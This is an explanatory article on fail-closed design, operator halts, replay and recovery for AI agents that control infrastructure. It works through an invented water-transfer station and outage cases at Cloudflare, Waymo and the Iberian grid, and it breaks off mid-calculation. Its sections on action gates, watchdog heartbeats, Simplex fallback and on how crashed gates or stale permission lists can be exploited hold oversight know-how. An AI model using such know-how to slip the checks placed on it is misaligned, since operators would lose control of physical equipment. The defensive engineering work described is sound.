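# Fail-closed design, operator halt, replay and recovery for AI-driven infrastructure controls

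## What does it mean for an automated control to fail closed?

An automated control fails closed if it responds to an error or a loss of its authority to act by refusing further action and moving to a restrictive state that its designers chose in advance. A control that fails open lets actions or flows continue unchecked after an error. Both designs are much older than artificial intelligence (AI), but they matter to AI now because organisations have begun to let AI systems advise on, and sometimes adjust, the equipment that runs power, water, transport and data centres.

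Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor or change physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains how OT differs from office computing. OT software acts directly on the physical world, so an error can injure people or harm the environment. Many of the processes also run continuously, and operators must often plan an outage days or weeks ahead. Restarting a faulty component, the usual remedy in an office, is therefore usually unacceptable. A control that stops whenever something looks wrong has drawbacks too, and its designers have to weigh them before any fault happens.

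### From sensor to actuator

The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the level of water in a tank, and sends the reading to a controller. The controller compares the reading with a set-point, which is the value the operator wants, and sends a correction to an actuator, the part that moves something. NIST's examples of actuators include control valves, breakers, switches and motors. The process changes, the sensor takes a new reading and the loop runs again. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

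The controller at a field site is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer with a stored program. A PLC that starts a pump whenever the level in a tank falls below a mark is ordinary automation with no AI, and it too can fail open or closed.

Supervisory software sits above the control loops. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from scattered sites, shows them to operators in a control centre and sends their commands back. A distributed control system does similar work within a single plant. The control centre reads its field devices at intervals (NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples), so its data is always slightly out of date. Many field devices also hold local programming that lets a site keep running without instructions if it loses its link to the centre.

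Some processes have a further layer, the safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, logic and final actuators used only to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold. Engineers call this a trip. A safe state is a physical condition that avoids a given hazard for as long as the plant can hold that condition. According to NIST, the safety system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in those controls does not impair it. Older installations kept the two physically unconnected, while some modern ones allow them to communicate. If an AI model in the ordinary control layer has no path to the safety system's thresholds or logic, the trip will still work even when the model fails badly.

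### An invented water-transfer station

Suppose a town draws its water from a tank. A pump fills the tank through an inlet valve, and an AI agent controls both. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools or control interfaces. Water enters at 0.15 m³/s when the pump is running and the valve is open, and the town uses 0.05 m³/s. The tank now holds 720 m³ and can take another 6 m³ before it overflows.

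If a fault leaves the pump running and the valve open, the level rises at the difference between the two flows:

6 m³ ÷ (0.15 − 0.05) m³/s = 60 seconds to overflow.

If filling stops instead, the town lives on what the tank holds:

720 m³ ÷ 0.05 m³/s = 14,400 seconds, or four hours of supply.

The station's process safety time for the overflow hazard is 60 seconds. This is the time between a dangerous fault and the harm it causes if nothing intervenes, and it is short for supervisory software. A control centre that polls the station every 5 seconds will collect about twelve readings in that minute. One that polls every 60 seconds may collect only one, possibly as the water reaches the rim. Stopping the flow prevents the overflow, but after four hours this restrictive state becomes a hazard itself.

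### Four roles for AI

How an AI failure reaches the water depends on what lies between the model and the actuator. Four roles are worth separating.

| Role | Where the AI's output goes | Example at the station | If the output suddenly stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | To a person | A message recommends that the operator stop filling | The operator works from the ordinary displays |
| Changing set-points | To the controller | The AI raises the target level of the tank | The controller holds the last target |
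| Commanding equipment | To the actuator | The AI starts the pump and opens the valve | The equipment stays as it was, unless a fallback moves it |
| Acting as a language-model agent | To any of these, through software tools | The agent reads the level, looks up a demand forecast and calls a "start pump" function | A task of several steps may end half done |

The fourth role overlaps with the others, since an agent can advise, write set-points or command equipment. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and its partner agencies, describes such an agent as a large language model (a model that produces text in answer to text) joined to external tools, data sources, memory and a planning process. It can pursue a loosely specified objective over many steps, and some agents create sub-agents for parts of the work. Unlike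 a conventional controller, which has a fixed list of outputs, an agent may make any call that its tools permit, so it is harder to list in advance what "further action" a fail-closed control must refuse.

The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for AI that advises operators. The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and ASD's ACSC includes a table of AI uses at each level of a plant, from field devices up to business networks. At the supervisory levels, the table lists models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators, predict maintenance needs, or give operators recommendations. It includes both established and potential uses, so an entry doesn't prove that any plant has installed such a system. Emerson, which makes control systems for power and water plants, describes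 a virtual advisor and AI agents that help power-plant operators analyse alarms and speed up start-up. This is Emerson's account of its own product, but the role it describes is clearly advisory.

The evidence that models write set-points is weaker. No entry in the agencies' table describes a model doing so. A January guest column in Water Online (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that predicts a surge of biological load at a treatment works two hours ahead, aerates early while energy is cheap, and executes the set-point change itself. The column illustrates the role clearly, but it is poor evidence that anyone has deployed such an agent.

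Most documented cases of AI directly commanding equipment come from laboratories. The agencies' table notes that some modern PLCs run small pre-trained models for tasks such as local anomaly detection, load balancing and maintaining a known safe state, but it describes these models as classifiers, so it is unclear how far their output controls equipment. Sandia, a US national laboratory, has tested an AI controller that keeps grid voltage steady, first in simulation and then with commercial inverters and battery hardware connected to a real-time simulation of a grid.

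ASD's ACSC states that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors". The scenarios in the same guidance, which include procurement approvals, customer-support tickets and software patches, are all office work, and it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. OATI's *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* reports on a 2026 panel where the software vendor, the California grid operator and a national laboratory discussed field experience with such systems. The panel indicates real activity in the sector but does not establish that a language-model agent opens a breaker anywhere. *From manual to autonomous*, a vendor's blog post by Debard and Tavares, reports that Hawaiian Electric used AI agents to cut the time for a query about regulatory documents from five minutes to five seconds, a task where a failure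 delays paperwork.

Utilities have little reason to publish how they control their equipment, so the limited published evidence for the last three roles may understate their use. Even so, a claim that "AI runs the grid" or "AI runs the waterworks" is unclear unless the speaker specifies which of the four roles they mean.

### Fail-closed, fail-open, fail-safe and fail-operational

Fail-closed, fail-open, fail-safe and fail-operational mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. Fail-closed and fail-open describe what a control does to the actions it governs when it fails. Fail-safe means that the system reaches a safe physical state on failure. Fail-operational means that the system keeps delivering its essential function after a fault, perhaps at reduced capacity. A control can fail closed and still leave the plant unsafe if the restrictive state is dangerous.

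The nearest thing to a common reference is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards that organisations adapt to their own systems. Its control on failing in a known state (SC-24) is a sentence with three blanks. The organisation has to fill in the state to which the system will fail, the types of failure and the components that this covers, and the information that the system must preserve while failing. For the water station a first attempt might read as follows:

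- known state: pump off and inlet valve shut;
- failures: loss of the level signal, silence from the agent, or an error in the software that checks its commands;
- information to preserve: the last level reading, the positions of the pump and valve, and any command that the station has not yet confirmed.

The third blank is easy to neglect, but NIST includes it because saved state information lets the system restart with less disruption. NIST also distinguishes failing to a known state, which protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, from failing to a known *safe* state, which helps to prevent injury and destruction of property. Predictability is the weaker property, because a station that always fails with the pump running is predictable even when running the pump is unsafe.

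The catalogue also has an entry for "fail secure" (SC-7(18)), which requires that when a boundary device such as a firewall or gateway breaks, the failure does not let outside information in or release information without authorisation. A separate entry, "deny by default" (SC-7(5)), covers normal operation and requires a working device to refuse any network connection that no rule permits. The same distinction applies to an action gate, a check outside the AI model that every proposed action must pass before it takes effect. A gate that refuses every command not on a strict list denies by default, but it fails open if a crash makes it pass all commands straight to the pump.

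Under NIST's "Fail-safe procedures" control (SI-17), an organisation pairs each failure condition, such as a loss of communications, with a procedure that includes alerting operators and telling them what to do next. NIST's list of possible next steps includes shutting down processes, restarting the system, re-establishing settings and doing nothing. Doing nothing is sound where the plant is already in a safe state and any movement would add risk.

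"Safe mode" (CP-12) comes closest to fail-operational design. Under predefined conditions, the system restricts itself to selected functions, and either an operator or an automatic trigger can start the mode. NIST's OT guide describes a similar process for whole plants, called graceful degradation, in which a plant moves from normal operation with full automation, to emergency operation with less automation and more operator involvement, to manual operation with no automation. In the manual fallback, people run the process with conventional controls and without the AI. At the station, an operator could run the pump by hand for about 20 minutes in every hour, enough to replace the 180 m³ that the town draws in that hour. The agent's controls have then failed closed while the station remains operational.

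The definition of fail-closed should include loss of authority, because a control can work correctly when it is no longer authorised to act. For example, an operator may have withdrawn the agent's permission, or its credentials may have expired. ASD's ACSC describes a scenario in which the system checks an agent's permissions once, at start-up, and the agent keeps using them, which lets an attacker exploit an approval that should no longer be valid. A fail-closed gate blocks any action whose authorisation it cannot confirm.

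### The trouble with the word "closed"

The word changes its meaning from one trade to the next, and the changes run in opposite directions.

| Device | When closed | When open |
|---|---|---|
| Valve | Stops the flow | Lets the flow through |
| Circuit breaker | Passes current | Cuts the current |
| Software gate | Denies the request | Allows the request |

Suppose a breaker feeds the pump motor at the water station. To stop filling, the inlet valve must close and the breaker must *open*. Under a specification that "all devices fail closed," the valve would shut but the pump would keep running against it. "Closed" has a fourth sense in "closed loop," which is a control loop in which the output affects the input, as when a level reading corrects a pump. This sense has nothing to do with failure.

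The software sense of "closed" causes a subtler mistake. Suppose the station's action gate crashes while the tank is filling and fails closed only in the narrow sense that it denies every later request. The agent detects the rising level and requests a pump stop, but the gate denies that request too. The pump keeps running, and the tank overflows within the minute. The definition therefore requires the control both to refuse further action and to move to a restrictive state. A gate that only refuses requests leaves the plant in its current condition, which may be the worst one available when a process is under way. The practical remedy is to write down physical conditions, such as "pump stopped, inlet valve shut", and to use "closed" only for the behaviour of the control.

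### Halt, playback, re-execution, resume and recovery

An agent's work can end because it fails or because somebody stops it. Other terms describe what happens after a stop.

A halt is an order after which no further action by the agent takes effect. The definition refers to effects because commands the agent has already issued may still be in transit. If the agent sends "open the valve" over a slow radio link and the operator orders a halt one second later, the command is an in-flight action, meaning one issued before the halt that has not yet taken effect. The halt is incomplete until something cancels or blocks that command, even if the operator's screen shows otherwise. A halt also does not necessarily stop the physical process. If the agent is halted while the pump is running, the pump keeps running unless the halt also triggers a move to the restrictive state.

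"Replay" can mean playback, re-execution or, in security, a type of attack. Playback is reading recorded events to see what happened, such as the level at 14:02, the command at 14:03 and the valve position afterwards. Re-execution is running the agent or its software again on recorded inputs. Unlike playback, re-execution can move a valve if someone forgets to disconnect the test system from the station. It may also fail to reproduce the original behaviour because engineers usually build randomness into language models, as CISA and ASD's ACSC note, so the same input can produce a different response. In a replay attack, an intruder captures a valid authentication message and sends it again to gain access.

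Resuming a halted run means continuing it from a saved point, which is difficult in a physical system because conditions can change during the halt. Suppose the operator halts the agent and stops the pump when the tank has 6 m³ of space left, then resumes the run an hour later. The town has drawn 180 m³ in the meantime, but the saved point still records the tank as nearly full. An agent that relies on that record will plan for the wrong water level.

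Recovery is the broadest of these ideas. NIST divides the return to service into two stages. Recovery means carrying out the contingency plan to restore essential functions, and reconstitution means then bringing the system back to full operation. Reconstitution includes switching off temporary arrangements, assessing the restored system, restarting continuous monitoring and, where required, authorising the system again. The target is a known-good state, a configuration that someone has verified as correct and free of compromise. Rollback, which restores software, data or settings to an earlier version, is one way to reach that state.

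Rollback reverses changes to information, as when software uses a database's transaction journal to reverse an entry. Physical effects cannot be rolled back, so the operator can only compensate, which means taking a new action to offset the earlier one, such as draining a tank that the agent has overfilled or pumping out a flooded yard. After a fault at the station, the crew might have the tank filling again under manual control well within the four hours, which is recovery in NIST's sense, but they could need weeks to decide whether the agent may control the pump again.

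## Which state is safe, and when does failing closed cause harm?

At the water-transfer station, stopping the pump and shutting the inlet prevents an overflow but leaves the town with at most four hours of water, or two hours if the tank is half full when the fault occurs.

A claim that a state is safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which hazard the state protects against and for how long. For the station, "pump stopped, inlet shut" should be followed by an explanation that this state prevents overflow for as long as it lasts, but protects the supply only until the tank falls to 180 m³. At that point, one hour of water remains and somebody must start filling the tank again.

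### Fuel valves, cooling valves and reactors

If the flame in a gas burner goes out while gas keeps flowing, the gas can collect and explode. The fuel valve should therefore close when it loses power or its control signal. A valve that admits cooling water to a chemical reactor should usually open instead, because the reaction gives off heat whether or not the controller is working.

Engineers build this choice into the hardware. During normal operation, compressed air or an electric current holds the valve against a spring. If the air or current is lost, the spring pushes the valve to the position the engineers chose, without relying on software. One power cut can therefore correctly close the fuel valve and open the cooling valve on the same site.

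Stopping a process may not remove its hazard. In a nuclear reactor, control rods can end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive products of earlier fission keep decaying and releasing heat. This decay heat is roughly 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full thermal power just after shutdown, and still about 1 per cent a few hours later. For a reactor rated at 3,000 MW of heat, that is about 200 MW at first and 30 MW later. The cooling therefore has to be fail-operational, even though the chain reaction has to fail closed. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the three running reactors shut down when the earthquake struck, but they melted down after the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems.

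### Four fallbacks compared

When an AI controller fails, a plant can stop, hold the last setting, revert to a conventional controller, or continue at reduced capacity. The table applies each of these responses to the station.

| Fallback | What happens at the station | Time until harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The pump stops and the inlet shuts | Up to four hours, when the town runs dry |
| Hold the last setting | The pump and valve stay as they were | 60 seconds if a nearly full tank was filling; up to four hours if the pump was off |
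| Revert to a conventional controller | A PLC starts the pump at a low mark and stops it at a high one | None, while the level sensor and PLC work |
| Continue at reduced capacity | An operator runs the pump by hand for 20 minutes in each hour | None, while someone stays on site and can read the level |

Stopping suits a metal press or a saw, which can stand idle without harming anyone. It is wrong where the process keeps producing heat or pressure after shutdown, where people depend on its output, or where the stopped equipment gets in the way of others.

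Holding the last setting works when the process is in balance and changes slowly. Suppose the agent had throttled the inlet to 0.05 m³/s, exactly what the town uses. The level would then stay constant after a failure. But if demand fell to 0.02 m³/s at night, the surplus of 0.03 m³/s would fill the remaining 6 m³ in 200 seconds.

A conventional controller keeps regulating the process, which often makes it an attractive fallback, but it is the wrong one if it relies on whatever has just failed. A PLC that reads the same broken level sensor as the agent will make the same mistake. It can also inherit a bad instruction. If the agent raised the target level above the tank's rim before it failed, the PLC will overfill the tank. The switch to the PLC must therefore also reset the target to a preset value.

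Running at reduced capacity is the wrong fallback when the failed component is the one that kept the process safe. For example, pumping at a third of the normal rate is harmless if the level gauge works, but if the gauge has failed, it only delays the overflow. This fallback also tends to rely on people, and a plan that needs one attentive operator per station may fail if twenty stations have faults at once.

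### Cloudflare: a bot filter that stopped the traffic

"When in doubt, stop" is a natural rule for a control that cannot detect whether it is working. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks, accidentally tested this rule on 18 November 2025. Visitors to many of those websites began to see error pages.

Cloudflare (2025) traced the outage to its bot filter, a machine-learning model that scores each request so that customers can block automated programs. The model bases its scores on traits of the request, called "features", which are listed in a file. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that loaded it had reserved memory for 200. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions on a database. The query that built the file then began to return duplicate rows, which pushed the file over the limit. The loading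 code was written as if this error could never happen, so it crashed. The proxy, the program that handles customers' traffic, then returned errors for every request that needed the filter. The failure was in ordinary software that read the model's input, not in the model's predictions.

Customer traffic first showed errors at 11:28. Cloudflare rebuilt the file every five minutes, and at first only part of the database produced bad copies, so the network failed, recovered and failed again. That pattern led the engineers to suspect an attack. At 14:24 they stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had sent out an earlier version and most traffic was flowing. The last services recovered at 17:06. Cloudflare's December repair plan, *Code Orange* (2025), puts the failure at about two hours and ten minutes, but the company's timeline shows about three hours between the first errors and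 the main repair.

The same bad file had different effects across the company's products:

- The newest proxy returned errors, so visitors could not reach the sites behind it.
- The older proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who blocked bots turned away real people, while those who ignored the score noticed nothing.
- Access, a service that checks logins, refused new users and left existing sessions alone.
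- The email filter went on delivering messages with less accurate spam detection. Cloudflare saw no critical effect on customers.

The older proxy shows how hard it is to pick a neutral default. It assigned a score of zero and let the software continue, but customers' own rules treated zero as a sign of a bot, so a control that appeared to fail open in practice blocked many visitors. At 13:05 engineers moved Access and a storage service onto the older proxy as a fallback, but it had the same fault, with milder effects.

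Blocking everything made little sense for the bot filter, because letting some unwanted programs through does much less harm than losing the whole site. In its December plan, Cloudflare accepted that the proxy should have let traffic pass with a rough classification. For Access, failing open is the greater harm, because a login check that lets everyone in exposes whatever it protects.

Cloudflare has since replaced the single rule with an order of preference, which it described in 2026 after finishing the work. A system that receives unreadable data should first keep using the last configuration that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If it has none, it fails open or closed according to a review of that function. The bot filter now keeps its old file, or lets traffic through if that file is missing. Engineers also release configuration changes in stages, with automatic rollback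 if errors rise. The November change had gone everywhere almost at once, as did another on 5 December 2025 that took down 28 per cent of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes.

Failing stale is less suitable for an AI agent's permissions, because an old list can restore access that somebody has withdrawn, whereas an old bot file just loses some accuracy. If an operator removes the agent's right to run the pump and the station cannot load the new list, keeping the old one leaves the agent in control.

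### Waymo: cars that waited for an answer

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across the city. It began at about 1:09 p.m. and affected about 130,000 electricity customers, according to ThaiCERT's *Waymo Temporarily Suspends Service After Power Outage in San Francisco* (2025). Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving taxi company, had cars on the streets at the time, so in this case an AI system was controlling the equipment.

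Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where every driver halts and takes a turn. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from the company before it proceeds. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some cars waited for responses on streets that were already jammed. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

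Waymo has not said how many requests arrived or how long the cars waited, but an example with invented figures shows how such a backlog grows. Suppose the staff can answer 10 requests a minute and normally receive 2, so each car gets a prompt reply. During a power cut, many cars ask for help at once, and 15 requests arrive each minute, each as reasonable as on a normal day. The queue grows by 5 cars a minute, so after 20 minutes it holds 100 cars and the next car to ask waits 10 minutes.

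Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the road with their hazard lights flashing. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home and that his driver had to swerve between them. These reports show that cars obstructed traffic, but not what share of the fleet was involved.

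Waymo then paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company presents this as its own decision, but the San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie had called the company to ask it to remove the cars, after hearing that they were obstructing emergency vehicles. Whoever prompted the change, it moved the cars to a better stopped state, because a car parked at the kerb doesn't block an ambulance the way a car stopped in the middle of a junction can.

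Waymo's remedy is to send the cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce confirmation requests, but it removes some human checks. Waymo has published no figures on whether the cars' unconfirmed choices at dark junctions are as safe as the confirmed ones, so outsiders can't yet judge the trade-off.

### The Iberian blackout: protection that fed a collapse

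On 28 April 2025, the power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. The devices at the centre of the event were ordinary protection relays and plant controls, with no AI. They are relevant here because each one disconnected its own equipment when the voltage rose too high, which looks safe if you consider only that equipment.

The collapse depended on reactive power, which is energy that flows back and forth between the grid and equipment containing coils or capacitors. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the local voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it in fixed proportion to the real power they generated, regardless of the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes the resulting feedback loop. When a plant disconnects, it stops absorbing reactive power, and the lines that carried its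 output become less loaded. Both effects raise the voltage, which disconnects more plants.

The grid had been unsettled for half an hour. Between 12:03 and 12:22, operators responded to two bouts of oscillation with measures such as reconnecting lines and reducing exports. The oscillations subsided, but the measures also raised voltages. The timings below combine details from three sources. The first is *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a media briefing by investigators convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators. The others are Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* and, for the final moment, Digital Substation.

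| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, taking 355 MW of generation with it |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect: 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect: 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
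| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |
| 12:33:29 | The blackout is complete |

The three large disconnections totalled 2,010 MW. Spain and Portugal then lost all their demand, 25,638 MW and 5,900 MW respectively, according to Digital Substation. The full blackout came 32 seconds after the Granada event. Operators had equipment in reserve that could have absorbed more reactive power, but they had to switch it by hand. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 per cent of that capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. Portugal's grid was fully restored shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning.

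The investigating panel judged that many of the disconnections were incorrect. Power Magazine reports its findings that some plants had set their protection to act below the voltage they were required to withstand, and that others disconnected instantly when a short delay would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the applicable requirements. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, had already called the disconnections that started the cascade incorrect. It had an interest in that conclusion, because the Spanish government blamed the operator's planning as well as the premature disconnections (Giorgi, 2025, *Spanish government identifies critical failures in the 28-A blackout*). The panel's findings on protection settings support part of the operator's case but do not clear it, and the panel declined to assign liability to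 anyone.

Following the rules would not have guaranteed a good outcome either, because a compliant plant could still disconnect just above the permitted operating voltage. Spain allowed its 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV, but plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age.

Load shedding, the automatic disconnection of customers to rebalance a grid that has lost generation, also failed to help, although the panel found that it worked as designed. It could not stop the collapse because its designers had built it to respond to falling frequency, and the danger came from rising voltage. According to Enlit, the Spanish government's report said the shedding may itself have raised the voltage by reducing the load on the lines.

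EPRI, a US electricity research institute, notes that overvoltage protection had already been disconnecting generation and customers in Spain frequently. ACER's *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022), on a 2021 incident, had stressed the need to prevent small generators on local networks from disconnecting. The 2026 panel recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection during normal running, when a single badly set relay causes little trouble and is easier to correct.

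### When every unit takes the same fallback

The fallbacks for the cars in San Francisco and the solar plants in Spain made sense for each unit alone, but they used up something the units shared. The cars took road space and the attention of remote staff, and the plants removed the reactive power absorption that held their neighbours' voltage down. Testing a single car or relay would not have revealed either problem.

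AI controllers can make this worse, because an operator may install the same model at many sites and update them together. Suppose a regional utility runs 50 stations like the one in this example, all with full tanks and the same agent. A faulty update makes every agent fail, and every station shuts its inlet. The utility planned for a single failure, where a crew can restart the pump by hand before the four hours run out. But it has only three crews, and each needs an hour per station, including travel. They reach 12 stations in time, and the other 38 towns run dry.

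Releasing updates to a few sites at a time limits how many can fail at once, which is the purpose of Cloudflare's staged rollout. This doesn't protect against an outside cause such as a power cut. For that, designers can let units keep running through a brief disturbance, or give each site a fallback that doesn't need a shared crew. Any delay in reacting must fit within the process safety time. For example, a station that will overflow in 60 seconds can take 10 seconds to check whether a bad reading persists.

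### Denial by default against continued service

Security engineers have a strong reason to prefer denial, because an attacker can bypass a check that fails open by crashing it. For example, if an action gate passes every command when it runs out of memory, an attacker can exhaust its memory to get a command through. A wrongly permitted action may also cause permanent harm, such as a data leak or an explosion, while a user who is wrongly refused can usually try again later.

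The argument for continuing when a control fails is that people cannot go long without some services. In a hospital or a waterworks, refusing an action is itself a harm, and a delayed action may come too late. Failing closed also lets anyone who can trigger the error stop the service. If a malformed message makes the station's gate shut the inlet, an intruder can empty the tank by sending one whenever the crew restarts the pump, without ever gaining permission to run the pump. The choice between failing open and failing closed therefore also determines which kind of attack becomes easier.

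Denying access can also obstruct repairs. During both of its outages, Cloudflare found that its security controls kept staff from the tools they needed, and that some of those tools depended on the systems that had failed. Customers without an active session could not log in to change their settings because the login page relied on a service that was down. Cloudflare has since built backup routes for authorising staff on 18 key services, and rehearsed them with more than 200 people in April 2026. Such emergency access needs tight controls because it becomes a weakness if an attacker finds it.

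The two arguments conflict less when a designer decides separately how each part of the system should fail. Cloudflare's login service refused new users while existing sessions continued. The station can similarly refuse all new commands from the agent while a conventional controller keeps the tank's water level between its marks. Where no independent controller exists, the conflict remains, and the designer has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from no action.

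### Choosing a fallback for each function and hazard

A single fallback for a whole plant will be wrong for some part of it. Designers should choose a fallback for each function, such as filling the tank or approving commands, and for each hazard that the function's failure can cause. The following sequence is one way to choose.

1. Write down the harm if the function acts wrongly and the harm if it stops acting, with the time until each one occurs.
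2. For each of the four fallbacks, describe the physical state that it produces and work out how long the plant can stay there, starting from the worst level or temperature that is likely at the time of the fault.
3. Remove any fallback that needs a sensor, network, power supply or person that the same fault could take away.
4. Assume that every similar unit takes the fallback at the same moment, and check what they would all be drawing on.
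5. Consider who could trigger the fallback on purpose and what they would gain.
6. Choose the fallback with the least harm, and name the next state, the person or device that starts it, and the deadline.

Applied to the station, the method gives a different answer in almost every row.

| Function and failure | Hazard | First fallback | Next step and deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling: the agent goes silent with the pump running | Overflow in as little as 60 seconds | Stop the pump and shut the inlet | The PLC takes over with preset marks, before the tank falls to 180 m³ |
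| Filling: the agent goes silent with the pump off | The town runs dry in up to four hours | Revert to the PLC | None needed while the level sensor works |
| Measuring: the level sensor fails | Overflow or an empty tank, with no warning of either | Stop the pump and shut the inlet | An operator reads a separate gauge and pumps by hand; the deadline runs from the last trusted level |
| Approving commands: the action gate crashes | A wrong or malicious command reaches the pump | Refuse the agent's commands and stop filling | The PLC takes over by a route that bypasses the agent, before the tank falls to 180 m³ |
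| Forecasting: the demand forecast is missing | Pumping at expensive hours | Use last week's pattern | Replace the forecast within days |

In the sensor row the deadline can be much shorter than four hours. If the last trusted reading was 360 m³ and arrived half an hour before anyone noticed the fault, the town may have drawn 90 m³ since then. The crew should plan for 270 m³, which lasts an hour and a half, and start pumping within half an hour to keep the final hour in reserve.

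## How is fail-closed behaviour built around an AI controller?

A fallback such as "pump stopped, inlet shut" protects the station only if something other than the failed agent can trigger it. Engineers therefore surround the AI model with ordinary programs and devices that check its input data, limit the requests it can make, test each request outside the model and monitor whether the controller is still running. When a check fails, a simpler controller can take over, and the AI regains control only under conditions the designers wrote down beforehand.

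Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* argues that no single control can catch every failure. It recommends stronger controls when the stakes are high, an action is hard to reverse, or the agent can choose freely among many tools. An agent that runs a town's pump needs strong controls even if it has few tools, because a flood would be serious and irreversible.

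### Inputs, limits and the action gate

Before a level reading reaches the agent, a small program at the station can check that the reading is recent, lies between empty and full, and has not changed faster than the water level can. The pump delivers 0.15 m³/s, so the tank cannot gain more than 0.75 m³ in five seconds. A jump of 10 m³ in that time points to a faulty sensor or a forged message. A gauge stuck at one value can pass all these checks, so the program should also compare the reading with a second gauge or with the inlet flow.

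The next safeguard is to limit the commands the agent can issue. For example, its tools can reject any target level above 700 m³ and omit any function that changes the safety system's thresholds. These limits are crude, but they are dependable because they apply regardless of the model's assessment of the situation.

The action gate then compares the command with the state of the plant. "Start pump" is a permitted command, but it is the wrong one when the tank is almost full. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a gate for language-model agents with rules written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs. Their gate allows a call only if:

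- at least one rule permits it;
- every requirement that applies to it holds;
- no prohibition applies to it;
- the gate could evaluate all the relevant rules without an error.

The gate fails closed because of the condition about errors. Suppose a rule at the station prohibits starting the pump when the tank is full. If the level reading is missing, a carelessly written program may treat "the tank is full" as false and let the pump start. LeanGuard treats the missing reading as an error and refuses. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses a different convention for simulated military planning agents. A condition about the position of an object with no known location counts as false, so a record that does not yet exist never counts as being in the wrong place. This convention is sensible for records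 but would be dangerous for a missing water level.

The plant can also change after a command is approved but before it runs. LeanGuard ties a user's confirmation to one exact proposal and one state of the system, and accepts it only once. It also logs an approved call before running it, so the agent cannot repeat a single-use action while the outcome is unknown. At the station, an approval to start the pump, given when the tank had 200 m³ of space, should lapse if the tank has since filled.

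Checks of this kind take little time. The monitor in *Soteria* (2026), which guards an airline customer-service agent, adds negligible delay compared with the time the language model takes to respond.

### Heartbeats and the watchdog

A gate can check only the commands it receives. If the agent stops sending commands while the tank is filling, the pump keeps running. Engineers cover this case with a watchdog, an independent timer that triggers the fallback when a controller stops sending heartbeats, the signals that show it is still running.

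Suppose the agent sends a heartbeat every five seconds and the watchdog acts after three consecutive misses. Waiting for three reduces false alarms. If the radio link loses 1 per cent of heartbeats at random, about 173 of the 17,280 sent each day will be lost, and a watchdog that acted on every loss would keep shutting the inlet. Three consecutive losses would occur about once every two months. Real links tend to fail in bursts, so the true rate would probably be higher.

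The agent's control loop should send the heartbeat, because a separate background program could keep sending it while the agent is stuck. In a better design, the station issues a new number every few seconds and the agent returns it with the level reading it has just processed. This also defeats replay attacks that use old heartbeats. Even a fresh heartbeat shows only that the agent is running, and its decisions may still be bad.

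The watchdog also needs to be at the station, because a control centre that polls the site once a minute could react too late.

### The Simplex architecture

What takes over from the agent should be simple enough for engineers to verify. The Simplex architecture is the standard design for this. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while it was running. It has three parts:

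- an untrusted controller, which performs well but comes with no guarantee of safety;
- a trusted backup controller, which usually performs less well;
- a monitor with a switching rule, which decides which of the two is in control.

At the station, the agent is the untrusted controller and the PLC is the backup. A second copy of the agent would be a poor backup because copies of a learned system tend to share its design faults (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026). The backup also doesn't need to match the agent's abilities, a point that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to the design. The PLC can ignore electricity prices and tomorrow's demand if it keeps the tank from overflowing or running dry.

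The switching rule has to act while the backup can still recover the process. Engineers call the set of conditions from which it can do so the backup's recoverable region. Suppose the PLC needs 5 seconds to take control and the inlet valve needs 20 seconds to close. If the full flow continues until the valve shuts, the tank gains:

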